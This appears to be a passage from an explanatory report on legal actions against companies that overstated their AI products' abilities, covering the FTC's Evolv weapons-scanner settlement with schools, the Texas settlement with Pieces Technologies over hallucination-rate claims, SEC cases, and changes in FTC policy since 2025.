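A federal court approved Evolv's settlement on 5 December 2024. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid no fine. It may not make misleading claims about detection, false alarms, labour costs, test results or its use of AI, even through a product name, and it must have evidence for any claims it does make.

The order also gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts, which generally ran for several years. It covered schools and districts that had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Excluded from it were buyers that had:

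- run a pilot of at least 30 days before signing
- bought 15 or more scanners
- added scanners more than 45 days after first using them

The FTC may have reasoned that a school with a long pilot had relied more on its own experience than on the advertising. That would also explain why it left out schools that came back for more scanners, but not why it left out schools that placed one large first order.

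Schools that cancelled would owe nothing further, but the order gave them no refund. In 2021 the Supreme Court had ruled that the FTC can't use the power it relied on here to recover money for past deception. All five commissioners supported suing Evolv, but they disagreed about the right to cancel. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak argued in her 2024 concurring and dissenting statement that the contracts contained no such right and that the FTC had no authority to rewrite them. Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman two months later, thought the order was lawful because it only stopped Evolv from enforcing the contracts in future, though he put it "on the very edge" of the agency's authority. Given this disagreement, other buyers may not get the same remedy.

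### How many schools left

Evolv (2025) reported at the end of March that 65 education customers had been eligible to cancel, and that five had done so. Those five had 24 of the group's 237 scanners, and those 24 were worth about $445,000 a year to the company. Four other eligible customers had bought a total of ten more scanners since the settlement.

The count comes from Evolv, which had an incentive to publicise a low number. But the order required it to keep records of who cancelled and give them to the FTC on request, so a false count would have been risky.

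The order probably caused the five cancellations, since Holyoak's account suggests that the schools would otherwise have owed the remaining fees. The customers who cancelled were 8% of those eligible. That figure leaves out any school that disliked the scanners but waited for its contract to run out, and some of the unhappiest buyers may have left before the order. The school district in Utica, New York, for example, cancelled after a stabbing in 2022, two years before the FTC acted.

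Cera and Koppelman interviewed school officials about why they were staying with Evolv in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action As Weapons Detection Company Hopes*. An investment fund affiliated with the article's publisher held Evolv shares at the time, so the publisher had a financial interest in good news. Still, some of the officials' reasons are persuasive. The safety director of a school district in Madera had police officers walk through the scanners with "every weapon imaginable" before relying on them. Rio Rancho's schools in New Mexico said their security staff routinely tested the equipment.

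Other officials pointed to the weapons the scanners had found, or to the lack of serious incidents. This evidence is weaker because nobody records a knife that gets through and isn't used.

The notice that schools received may also have influenced their decisions. The FTC set its wording, and its only criticism was one sentence reporting that the FTC had called some of Evolv's marketing claims misleading. A school had to follow a link to learn about the missed knife or the 50% false alarm rate. Cancelling also meant finding another way to screen students, and all five schools that cancelled asked to keep their scanners until the end of the school year.

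The order doesn't seem to have put off many new buyers either. MarketBeat, an investor news site, reports that Evolv said it added 65 education customers in 2025, though it might have added more without the case. One Tennessee sheriff's office promised to "diligently evaluate other technologies" before spending more on Evolv's. That would count as an effect on purchasing if the office then chose a different product.

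### A hallucination rate in Texas hospitals

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records for doctors and nurses. In September 2024 it settled with the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, over its advertised rate of "hallucinations", meaning false or misleading output. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used the product, and the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries.

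Pieces had advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" rate below one per 100,000. The two limits are equal, and a hospital couldn't tell from the figures alone how a critical error differs from a severe one, or whether the rates are per summary, per sentence or per some other unit. If the severe rate is per summary, 5.4 million summaries would contain at most about 54 severe errors. If it is per sentence and each summary has 20 sentences, the limit would be about 1,080.

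Supporting either version takes a lot of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that severe errors affect fewer than one summary in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours.

Paxton's office called the figures "likely inaccurate", but no court ruled on whether they were. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it "believes strongly" it had stated its rate accurately.

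Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* says the settlement requires Pieces either to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or to have a third party substantiate them. The company can therefore keep advertising a rate that no outsider has checked, as long as it defines the rate and doesn't otherwise mislead. The definition is still useful, because a hospital that knows what counts as a severe error can look for such errors in its own records. Pieces also agreed to make sure hospital staff know how far to rely on the software, according to *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG* in Becker's Hospital Review.

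The agreement lasts five years, and Pieces says the attorney general can cancel it on request after one year. Reports of the settlement don't mention any hospital dropping the product or changing its contract.

### Claims made to investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also take action against suppliers that exaggerate their AI to investors. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which it accused of claiming to use AI in ways they didn't. They paid a total of $400,000.

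The SEC's January 2025 case against Presto Automation is closer to the problem buyers face. Presto sold restaurants an AI system for taking drive-through orders and told investors that the system eliminated the need for human order-taking. The SEC found that most orders needed human help. It imposed no fine, and the case did nothing for the restaurants, because securities law protects investors. The SEC was also investigating Evolv when the company settled with the FTC.

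These rules can still help buyers. A listed company risks an SEC case or a shareholder lawsuit if it misleads investors, so buyers have reason to ask about a claim that appears in its sales brochure but not in its annual report.

### The FTC's policy since 2025

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and change or withdraw any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December the agency withdrew its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant could generate fake customer reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order Pursuant to White House AI Action* calls this the first FTC action under the plan.

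In the Rytr case, the FTC had objected to what customers could do with the tool, not to an inflated capability claim. Under its new leadership, it decided that the potential for misuse did not by itself break the law. In the same announcement, it promised to keep pursuing companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI". The Workado complaint, from April 2025, also came after the change of administration, which suggests that the rule on evidence still has support.

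*No More Rytr's Block*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, counts more reopened FTC orders in 2025 than in any earlier year and warns that "little should be considered safe". Suppliers that use the Evolv settlement as a guide to what they may advertise could be relying on a view the FTC no longer holds. The Evolv order would be harder to undo, because a court issued it.

Even before this change, the FTC acted against few AI suppliers. Rytr was one of five companies in Operation AI Comply, its 2024 campaign against deceptive uses of AI. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* notes that three of the five cases were about deceptive business opportunities, an old type of fraud now marketed with AI. Only the case against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", was mainly about whether a product worked as well as claimed. California's ban on false statements by frontier developers wouldn't fill the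 gap, because it doesn't cover ordinary accuracy claims.

Enforcement also comes late. The schools that could leave Evolv had signed their contracts between 17 and 32 months before the court's order.

All this supports the view that buyers have to check claims themselves. When he settled with Pieces, Paxton said that hospitals "must consider whether AI products are appropriate" (Legal Newsline, *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*). Evolv responded to the FTC case by saying that it had always encouraged customers to test products independently (SecurityInfoWatch, *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*).

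This is good advice for a school buying scanners, which can borrow a few police officers for an afternoon and count what gets through, if it does so before signing a contract it can't cancel. It is much less useful to a hospital that has been promised fewer than one severe error in 100,000, because the hospital can't spare the staff to check enough summaries. Buyers facing such claims depend on the supplier's evidence, and a regulator may be the only outsider who can demand to see it.
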